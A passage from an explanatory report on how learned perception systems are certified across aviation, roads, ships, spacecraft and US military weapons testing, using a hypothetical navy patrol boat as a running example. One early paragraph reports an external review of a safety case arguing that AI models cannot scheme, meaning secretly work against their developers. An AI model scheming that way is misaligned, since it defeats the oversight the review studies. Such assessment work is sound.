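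This gives someone a reason to look for bad news, which the ordinary process does not. However, neither team can raise a problem it hasn't thought of, such as kayaks that the labelers left out. Successfully answering a long list of trivial defeaters may also make a case look stronger than it is. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that practitioners have to propose their own.

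Outside review can find faults in a case. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its AI models weren't capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers found that the company hadn't shown the argument to be logically sound. It had identified some defeaters but hadn't estimated their risks or explained why those risks were acceptable. These faults in the argument don't show that the models were dangerous.

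It is harder to say whether writing a case helps engineers find faults in the system itself. Habli and colleagues note that it is also unknown whether most other safety activities work and justify their cost. The navy could run a small test by planting ten known faults in the patrol boat's design documents and test records. One group of engineers would review them in the usual way, and another would spend the same amount of time building an assurance case from them. The navy would then count how many faults each group found.

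## How civil regulators approve learned systems in the air, on roads, at sea and in space

Engineers can write an assurance case for any machine, but a civil machine usually also needs a regulator's approval. The navy's patrol boat is exempt from most civil rules. But if a seaplane company wanted to use a version of the boat's perception model to warn pilots about small craft on the water ahead, it would have to satisfy an aviation authority, which in Europe is EASA.

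### EASA's learning assurance

One of aviation's standard software checks does not work for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code measure how much of it their tests have run, because code that never ran may contain an undetected fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network uses every neuron for every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

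EASA therefore adds a process called learning assurance, which it described in a concept paper in March 2024. The process turns the V-model into a W. The first V runs from requirements down to data and training, then up to tests of the trained model. The second runs down to installation on the aircraft's computer, then up to tests of the installed model.

The company starts by classifying its system. At Level 1, the AI helps a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not at all. A warning to the pilot is Level 1. The company also assesses what would happen if the model missed a canoe, and the result determines the development assurance level. EASA will not initially accept learned components at assurance levels A or B. For models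 trained without labels, it will accept only level D.

The requirements and the operating domain come next. The model's domain includes details that the aircraft's domain doesn't need, such as image brightness and blur from vibration. It can also be narrower than the aircraft's. If the seaplane may land in heavy rain but the model works only in light rain, the system has to detect heavy rain and alert the pilot that it is unavailable.

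The company then sets data requirements and collects separate datasets for training, validation and testing. For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data point with the other two. To prevent leakage between video frames, the company should also keep each flight's images in the same dataset. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data for situations that are hard to record, such as those beyond the aircraft's normal flight limits.

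Before training, the company records its choice of model, learning algorithm and error measures, and confirms that the model will not learn in service. It must also state a generalization bound, which here limits how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One formula EASA gives is

gap < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The number d measures how flexible this type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that the model could fit under every possible labeling. If d is one million and the company has one million independent images, the gap could be as large as 83 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests deriving the limit from a large separate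 test set for now.

After training, the company measures the model's performance on the test set and checks it against each requirement. It also checks the stability of both the learning algorithm and the finished model. To check the algorithm, it can retrain with a few images replaced, some labels wrong or a different random start, and see how much the result changes. This can reveal the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. To check the finished model, the company adds disturbances such as sensor noise to the inputs. It also tests the model in fog, on images from outside the domain, and on images designed to fool it. If the developers respond to a failure by changing the data or the training, they may need a new test set.

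The second V begins when engineers freeze the model and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. They must show that the conversion hasn't altered the model's behavior, then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests. Later tests use the actual camera. Choosing the computer is also difficult, because existing aviation guidance doesn't fully cover graphics processors.

Finally, the company reviews its own verification work. EASA expects the performance evaluation to cover every pair of parameters in the operating domain. With factors like the patrol boat's, 15 trials could do this. Showing a miss rate below 3% for each combination at 95% confidence would take at least 891 craft without a miss, because any two three-level factors have nine combinations and each needs 99 craft. The process gives a regulator plenty of material to examine, but the most important numbers are open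 to negotiation. EASA doesn't say how many cases each combination needs, and it generally lets applicants propose their own performance thresholds.

Because the concept paper isn't a rule, EASA applies it to individual projects through special conditions. EASA wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) after applicants proposed putting neural networks in small aircraft. The document requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in the concept paper's first edition. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, reported that EASA expected to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

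### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first formal rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and contains a general framework for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to each part of aviation. The regulations affected include those on aircrew licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes.

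EASA said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would ban learning during operation. Companies would have to define performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records that investigators can follow. The seaplane company could still retrain its model on the ground, but each new version would have to go through a controlled change process.

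The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Read literally, that would rule out most deep networks. EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to explain a network fully, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. EASA's approach is reasonable for the seaplane, whose pilot can still look out of the window, but harder to defend for a system that acts faster than a person can intervene.

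In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until August 12. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems, including those with nobody present during the operation.

Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system could do if it failed. According to an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal would also count safety benefits. If an applicant showed that an AI system made flying safer overall, the system's required assurance level could drop by one grade, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The seaplane company might argue that pilots would overlook fewer canoes with the warning system, but it would need reliable figures on how many they overlook today, which few companies have.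 The post also says applicants could gather evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs without affecting the flight.

Both documents were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) presented them to the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and the level C limit

Aviation authorities usually leave detailed methods to industry standards, which they recognize as an acceptable way to comply. For machine learning, the intended standard is ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been drafting. It follows the same W-shaped process as EASA's concept paper and covers aircraft and air traffic systems.

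The draft of August 2025 covered only models that train offline on labeled data and stay fixed afterward. Developers first assess the system's hazards as usual, and they can't use the standard if that assessment assigns level A or B. In a briefing, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee said this was because the technology is new. Its members were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026.

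They missed that date. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31. The level C limit appears to stand. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The follow-up documents EUROCAE plans for June 2027 include one on reinforcement learning but none on the higher levels.

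The limit is significant because levels A and B cover the failures that could kill people. The committee has described a complete process for developing a learned system, but it has not agreed that the process is good enough when lives depend directly on the result. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, also finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

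Even level C is demanding for a perception model. Suppose the seaplane's model misses 3% of craft, the aircraft meets one craft per flight hour, and a miss counts as a major failure. The model alone would cause 0.03 failures per flight hour, which is 3,000 times the ceiling of one in 100,000. The pilot and the other safeguards would have to catch all but one miss in 3,000. The committee accepts in its briefing that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and tolerated errors, a change from conventional software assurance, which treats every error as a fault to find and fix.

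Designers can often reduce the assurance level of one component by adding another that protects against its failure. EASA's 2024 paper doesn't allow such reductions for items inside a learned component, including the software that prepares its inputs and outputs. The restriction doesn't mention conventional monitors outside the component, so an applicant might still use runtime assurance to keep a network's failures from becoming catastrophic, but would have to persuade EASA that the monitor doesn't fail in the same situations as the network.

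### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The American FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual projects. When an applicant proposes something new, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that set out how to show compliance. The FAA treated the function as level D because it only gives advice.

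The case shows that a learned system can get through the existing American process, but it is weaker evidence that a camera-based system could. The altitude network copied a conventional algorithm, so engineers could calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they liked. They have no such algorithm for checking a network that recognizes canoes in camera images.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the statistical confidence in its output. This is a strong objection, because a careful process doesn't always produce a good network. But testing the finished model requires good test data, and a regulator can't judge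 those data without knowing how they were collected and labeled, so the seaplane company would need evidence about both the development process and the finished model.

Both authorities are initially restricting approval to systems that stay fixed after training. The FAA calls these "learned" systems and distinguishes them from "learning" systems, which keep changing.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have long used the standard ISO 26262 to control harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Waymo's cars, for example, could drive into coned-off lanes with every sensor and processor working.

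Engineers who apply ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that hides a traffic light, and then improve the function or restrict where the car may use it. They test known hazardous scenarios directly and search for unknown ones through simulation and driving until new ones become acceptably rare. For example, 3,000 hours of representative driving without a new hazardous scenario would show, with 95% confidence, that such scenarios arise less than once per 1,000 hours. Under the standard, the developer chooses and justifies the target.

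ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components. It covers safety requirements for the model, the life cycle of its datasets, testing, monitoring in service, and the argument that connects them. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must consider. It also calls for developers to define indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in service, that a claim in the case was wrong. For example, if a developer claimed that its car rarely entered closed lanes, each entry would count against the claim. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe particular road tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that ED-324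 draws on UL 4600.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. United Nations vehicle regulations have legal force in the countries that apply them, including those of the European Union, Britain and Japan. Under this system, called type approval, a manufacturer must get an authority's approval before selling a vehicle, and the other countries that apply the regulations then accept that approval.

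The first UN regulation on automated driving, No. 157, took effect in 2021. It originally covered cars that keep their lane at up to 60 kilometers per hour on motorway-like roads, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. Some of its requirements are exact. As first adopted, it required a car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed, after being visible for a short time, if the time to collision is more than

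v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in meters per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and assumes braking at 6 meters per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the car must cope with any cut-in that leaves more than 1.18 seconds, or about 12 meters. An authority can check this on a test track with a dummy vehicle. A few such tests establish that the car brakes hard enough, but they don't show how often its perception model would overlook an unusual trailer.

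It is impractical to write a formula for every situation a self-driving car could meet in a city, so UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, and reports on performance after sale. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so on that timetable the first approvals could come in 2027.

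The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, few of which address how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls once vehicles are in use, and states such as California can require permits and restrict them. Waymo's freeway ban and recalls are typical, since regulators acted after the cars had made mistakes on public roads.

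### Ships and the collision rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous merchant ships. The code mostly sets goals, such as safe navigation, and leaves designers to show how they meet them. Every ship must have a human master responsible for it, though the master may be on shore. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, gather experience with it, and then adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect on January 1, 2032. Until then, the country where a ship is registered decides whether to approve it, typically by judging whether it is as safe as a conventional ship.

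The code isn't meant for warships, but the international collision regulations of 1972 apply to the patrol boat as they do to other vessels. They are written for trained humans and require a vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing, act "in ample time", and follow good seamanship. The regulations give no numbers for these duties, so testers have to supply them.

Suppose the patrol boat and a ferry approach each other head-on, each at 10 meters a second, and are 2,000 meters apart. If the boat alone turns to starboard by an angle θ, they will pass at a distance of

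2,000 × sin(θ/2) meters

A 10-degree turn leaves 174 meters between the boat and the ferry, and a 30-degree turn leaves 518. If the test requires only 150 meters of separation, both turns pass. But under the rules, a change of course should also, if circumstances permit, be large enough for the other vessel to notice easily. The ferry's captain might miss a 10-degree turn, assume that the boat hadn't seen the ferry, and turn too. Testers should score the size and timing of the turn as well as the distance.

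Crossing encounters are harder to score. If the ferry has to give way, the boat must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the ferry is clearly not giving way, and it must act once the ferry can no longer prevent a collision alone. A boat that turns early breaks the rule, even if it passes at a safe distance. Experienced mariners may disagree about when the boat should act, so testers could ask several to judge recorded encounters and accept any response within the range they consider reasonable. With three or more vessels, the rules can require the boat to hold its course for one and turn for another, and no scoring formula defines good seamanship in that situation.

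Testers can run thousands of such encounters in a simulator and repeat a small number at sea. If the simulator gives the boat the exact positions of other vessels, the results don't measure how well its lookout works. The rules also treat ordinary motor vessels differently from sailing boats, fishing vessels and ships that can't maneuver freely, so a perception model that mistakes a trawler for a ferry can cause even a perfect route planner to break them.

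### Spacecraft

Space agencies and satellite companies mostly approve their own software. Governments license launches to protect the public, but they don't usually check whether a satellite's image classifier is accurate. The mission's owner decides whether the classifier is accurate enough, and could lose the satellite if that decision is wrong.

Europe's space standards body, ECSS, published a handbook on machine learning in November 2024. It advises projects on qualifying learned software within their existing engineering standards, but it imposes no requirements. NASA has largely relied on its general software rules, which require more work as the consequences of failure grow and are strictest for spacecraft that carry people. Those rules provide discipline and independent review, but no measure of whether a system's training images were good enough.

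The European satellite experiment Φ-sat-1 flew in September 2020 with a learned network to identify images that were more than 70% cloud, so that the satellite didn't waste its limited radio link on them. The developers had to validate the network before launch, when they had no images from the new camera in orbit, so they processed images from an older satellite, Sentinel-2, to imitate the new camera's (Giuffrida et al., *CloudScout*, 2020). The network was 92% accurate on the test images, with 1% false positives (usable images marked as cloudy).

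The results were good enough for this job, since a mistake loses only one photograph. They depended on how closely the processed images resembled those from the new camera, which nobody could confirm until the satellite was in orbit. The same evidence would be far too weak for a network that guided a lander.

### What each regime accepts as proof

| | Accepted as proof | Not approved | Who has to make the case |
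|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation | Compliance with each learning-assurance objective | Levels A and B for now; learning in service | Applicant, before service |
| American aviation | Evidence agreed with the FAA for one project | Learning in service, in the first approvals | Applicant, before service |
| UN road regulations | Audit, safety case, tests, then reports from service | Driving outside the approved conditions | Manufacturer, before sale |
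| American roads | Manufacturer's own certification; permits in some states | Little in advance; recalls and bans afterward | Largely the regulator, after a problem appears |
| Merchant ships | Case-by-case evidence of safety equal to a conventional ship | Ships without a responsible human master | Owner or builder, to the country of registration |
| Spacecraft | The project's own tests and reviews | Whatever the mission's owner rejects | Project team, to its own organization |

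Driverless cars already use learned perception where a failure could kill people, but European aviation regulators don't yet accept it for functions whose failure would be comparably serious. Much of the difference arises because cars are compared with human drivers, while aircraft must meet a much stricter limit. The American road death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. Aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is about 270 times lower. A driverless car can therefore be much safer than human drivers and still fall well short of the aviation standard.

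Evidence also accumulates faster for cars, because a large fleet can drive millions of miles a week and a car can usually stop when something goes wrong. The American system takes full advantage of this, but other road users bear some of the risk while the evidence accumulates. The system also depends on people noticing failures. A crash produces a report, but if a seaplane's model fails to detect a canoe and the plane happens to land safely beside it, there may be no record of the failure.

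## How armed forces test and approve autonomous systems

The armed forces have to judge the patrol boat themselves because no civil regulator has to approve it. In the United States, the officials who buy, test and approve such a boat mostly work for the same department. Two Department of Defense documents set out much of what they must do. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, covers the later trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether or not they carry weapons.

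### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Unarmed vehicles are exempt, so the original patrol boat needs no approval under this policy. If the navy armed it, the answer would depend on what the boat could do:

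| What the boat does | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports craft and carries no weapon | Outside the directive | Not needed |
| Fires only at craft an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Selects and shoots down drones attacking it, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised, defending a vessel | Not needed |
| Selects intruders' boats and jams their electronics | Autonomous, but non-lethal and without physical force | Not needed |
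| Selects and fires at intruders by itself | Autonomous | Needed before development and again before fielding |

A type of target doesn't count as a specific group. The boat would be a semi-autonomous weapon if its operator told it to fire at one flotilla, but an autonomous one if the operator told it to fire at every speedboat of a certain model.

The categories depend on who selects the target, regardless of the machine's error rate. Suppose an operator on shore sees only the craft that the perception model has marked as intruders, and has five seconds to decide about each. If the model marks a fishing boat, the operator may well accept the mistake. The weapon system would still count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even though its safety depended largely on the model.

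### From design to fielding

The contractor first trains and tests the model on its own data. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Formal development usually starts after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design.

Officials check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. The officials also want a preliminary legal review and a plan for trials under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Few test results exist at this stage, so they judge the design and the plan.

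Next, in developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its specification, including limits such as the patrol boat's 3%, and fix what they can. In operational testing, a separate military agency then checks whether ordinary sailors can carry out the mission with the boat.

For these later tests, Manual 5000.101 requires testers to keep an independent data set that developers never see, in addition to the ordinary test set, which developers may see. The independent set must not share any examples with the other sets, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

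The manual sets no limit on how often testers may reuse the independent set, and reuse weakens the test even if they reveal only whether a model passed. Suppose the set has 99 craft and the model must detect all of them. A model with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the contractor submits ten such versions, and each misses different craft, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The manual expects the set to grow over time, which helps if testers score each new version mainly on the new craft.

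Testers must also run the model on the boat's hardware, with the other components and human operators. They check whether operators can predict what the boat will do, notice when it behaves strangely, and react in time. Live-fire testing, which assesses how well a system can survive attack and damage its targets, must include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model.

Neither the directive nor the manual sets a minimum accuracy or number of trials. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels rather than to the minimum, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until methods for testing them mature. That is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning produced the program that beat an F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight trials.

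Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. This approval requires completed trials that assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and showed that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. A monitoring system must also be in place, and lawyers must have completed their review.

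A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. A retrained model can have the same design and job but miss different craft than the earlier version did, so it is unclear when retraining counts as a substantial difference. The program's staff would have to make that judgment.

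### What officials can waive

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if one of the reviewing officials asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping this option. The waiver covers only the two senior reviews, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

The director of operational test and evaluation can approve exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for systems on that office's oversight list. The department can't waive the federal law that bars a major weapons program from going past low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. But many drones and small boats cost too little to count as major programs.

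The directive also doesn't count exercises and experiments as fielding. The navy could therefore take an armed, autonomous boat to an exercise before the officials had approved it for operational use, but it couldn't send the boat on patrol until then.

The Pentagon widened the scope for waivers in January 2026, when its new AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Both the directive and the manual are department policy, so the board appears able to waive much of what they require. The department also has fewer people overseeing tests, because in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

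### An overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on September 3, and as of early December no revised version appears to be public.

The main argument about the revision is over definitions. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the department to treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If one program supplies software that finds intruders, a second supplies software that ranks them, and a third supplies an armed boat that attacks the highest-ranked one, each program might avoid senior review even though together they select and engage targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing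 definitions instead.

The broader definition is more useful for testing because errors can build up along the chain. If the first program finds 97% of intruders and the second ranks 90% of those correctly, the boat attacks at most about 87% of the right targets, a figure that neither program's own tests would produce.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers the Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its targeting principles. The revised principles describe future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. If the AI began to do so under human monitoring, the directive would require senior review for most offensive uses.

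### What the watchdog found

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*. It reviewed how the Pentagon applies its Responsible AI policy, which includes testing and monitoring. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each.

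| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four reported that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |

The six offices that identified risks may have been doing their job properly, since one purpose of testing is to find risks. The four that found none may have safer projects or have looked less carefully. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* also notes that some of the projects were at an early stage.

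The answers on monitoring are more worrying. The Responsible AI tenets are only guidance, but the directive requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The projects included target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels and a system of AI agents for Cyber Command based on a large language model, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's article *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*. The Navy's project is the closest real counterpart to the patrol boat's perception model.

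GAO warned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Even in a random sample, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%.

The Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 Responsible AI plan by April 2026, and its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help the services solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

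### Trials of boats and aircraft

In *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks*, Spredemann (2026) describes mixed results from military exercises. Some systems stalled, software behaved unpredictably outside controlled settings, and some of the clearest failures involved boats.

In July 2025, during a Navy test off California, an uncrewed boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second uncrewed boat hit it from the side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which revealed the accident, also reported that a few weeks earlier an uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain had to be rescued from the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems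 and autonomy software from another supplier.

In another failure off California, in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running software from the company Anduril rejected their inputs, shut down as a precaution and drifted, the Wall Street Journal reported. Stopping is often the safest response for a single boat at sea, but a dozen boats that stop together become obstacles, and the July collision shows what can happen if another boat doesn't avoid them.

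Testing the perception model alone would not have found these faults, which supports the manual's requirement to test the model together with the rest of the system. The reports don't give the number of successful runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

A few successful trials are also weak evidence of reliability. Two types of combat drone fired missiles in 2026, with one publicly reported shot each. Even if both shots counted as trials of a single system, two successes would show with 95% confidence only that the system works at least 22% of the time.

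The Army has also tested its target-recognition software for drones with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to improve it. It plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army trains the software on images from varied environments so that it can find camouflaged targets, a sensible response to uneven performance. The article gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well this training has worked.

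### The dispute over speed

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" military and sets new deadlines for development. In a speech that month, he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

The same reasoning appears in an October 2026 memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. A spokesperson contrasted a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum told officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to an official release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It also told them to reuse earlier test data and to grant temporary or conditional approvals when tests show the risk is low or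 manageable. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Project Agincourt extends this approach to uncrewed systems in general. Hegseth created it on September 30, 2026, to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The project will design a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

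Delaying a good system can lead to deaths, and so can fielding a bad one. Suppose 100 intruders approach a harbor each month and the present watch misses ten. A new autonomous patrol boat will miss five if it works as intended and 15 if it doesn't. Over six months, waiting to use a boat that works would let in 30 more intruders than using it right away, and using a boat that doesn't work would let in 30 more than keeping the present watch. The navy should therefore skip a six-month test only if the boat is more likely to work than not.

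A test seldom has to take that long. The 99 trials take about two days of continuous running, plus the time to arrange craft and wait for suitable weather. If the whole test took two weeks, delaying the use of a good boat would let in only two or three more intruders. The test would then be worthwhile unless the navy was already more than about 92% sure the boat was good. The case for testing is much stronger for an armed boat that might fire on a ferry.

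GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* puts the average time to deliver a weapon at about 12 years, and trials of this length account for little of it. However, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) cites an earlier GAO review that found testing problems add to the delay. Better simulators and more testers could shorten such delays without weakening the evidence.

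Supporters of faster fielding also argue that exercises and combat provide the best evidence. They are right that a real opponent will try things that no test designer has thought of, and the directive requires trials against opponents who adapt. But combat is a poor way to measure misses. If the patrol boat reports 200 intruders and crews find that 190 are real, the navy learns that the boat's precision is 95%. It doesn't learn how many intruders the boat missed, which the enemy may know but has no reason to disclose.

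Exercises can fill this gap if someone records the position of every craft. Without those records, an exercise is mainly a demonstration. Exercises also let the navy send out canoes on foggy nights instead of waiting for smugglers to do so.

The opposing argument is that shorter testing leaves failures undiscovered. If testers ran 30 trials instead of 99 and saw no misses, they could claim only that the miss rate was at most 9.5%. A model that missed 5% of craft would pass the shorter test about 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the full one.

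Critics of compressed testing have a better case when they ask for enough trials in a few important conditions, followed by limited use and monitoring, than when they ask testers to find every failure before fielding. That demand would keep every learned system out of service, and longer testing doesn't automatically find more kinds of failure.

The accidents off California partly support both sides. They happened during tests, which are meant to find faults, and frequent trials at sea probably exposed the faults sooner than years of laboratory work would have. But the accidents also show that the boats weren't ready for use.

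In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the think tank CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools, and that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. It also suggests adapting safety rules for trials, because a crash endangers fewer people when nobody is on board. These changes could make testing faster and more informative.

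Reusing old approvals is harder to justify for learned systems. The counter-drone memorandum barred the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change created a new risk. That rule is reasonable for a missile's fuse, but the patrol boat can exceed its limit after moving to a harbor with more traffic at night, even though nobody has changed the boat. Officials would need to count a different mix of conditions as a material change.

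Agincourt's testing may also lack independence, because the National Law Review expects one task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Its members would have a strong reason to want drones that work, since their own forces would depend on them. But they would also have fielding deadlines to meet, and might give promising results too much weight. A separate test agency would provide a useful check, especially now that the main oversight office has fewer people.

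### Legal reviews of new weapons

A weapon that meets its specification can still be unlawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined, and although the United States hasn't, its own policy requires legal reviews.

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. The last question is mostly about accuracy for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon the answer also depends on how well the machine distinguishes military targets from civilians, so lawyers need evidence from testers.

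The evidence needed depends on where the weapon will be used. Suppose an armed version of the patrol boat fires at 97% of hostile craft and mistakenly at 1% of civilian ones. In a busy harbor where five of every 1,000 craft are hostile, it would fire at about five hostile craft and ten civilian ones. In a war zone where 500 of every 1,000 are hostile, it would fire at 485 hostile craft and five civilian ones. Civilian craft would make up about two-thirds of those the same weapon fires at in the harbor, but only about 1% in the war zone.

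A lawyer therefore needs the rate of mistaken attacks for each important kind of civilian craft, the expected traffic, and the limits on where and when the boat may fire. An average accuracy figure is almost useless. To show with 95% confidence that the boat fires at no more than 1% of civilian craft, testers would need 299 encounters without a mistake. A limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such encounters, most of which would have to be simulated.

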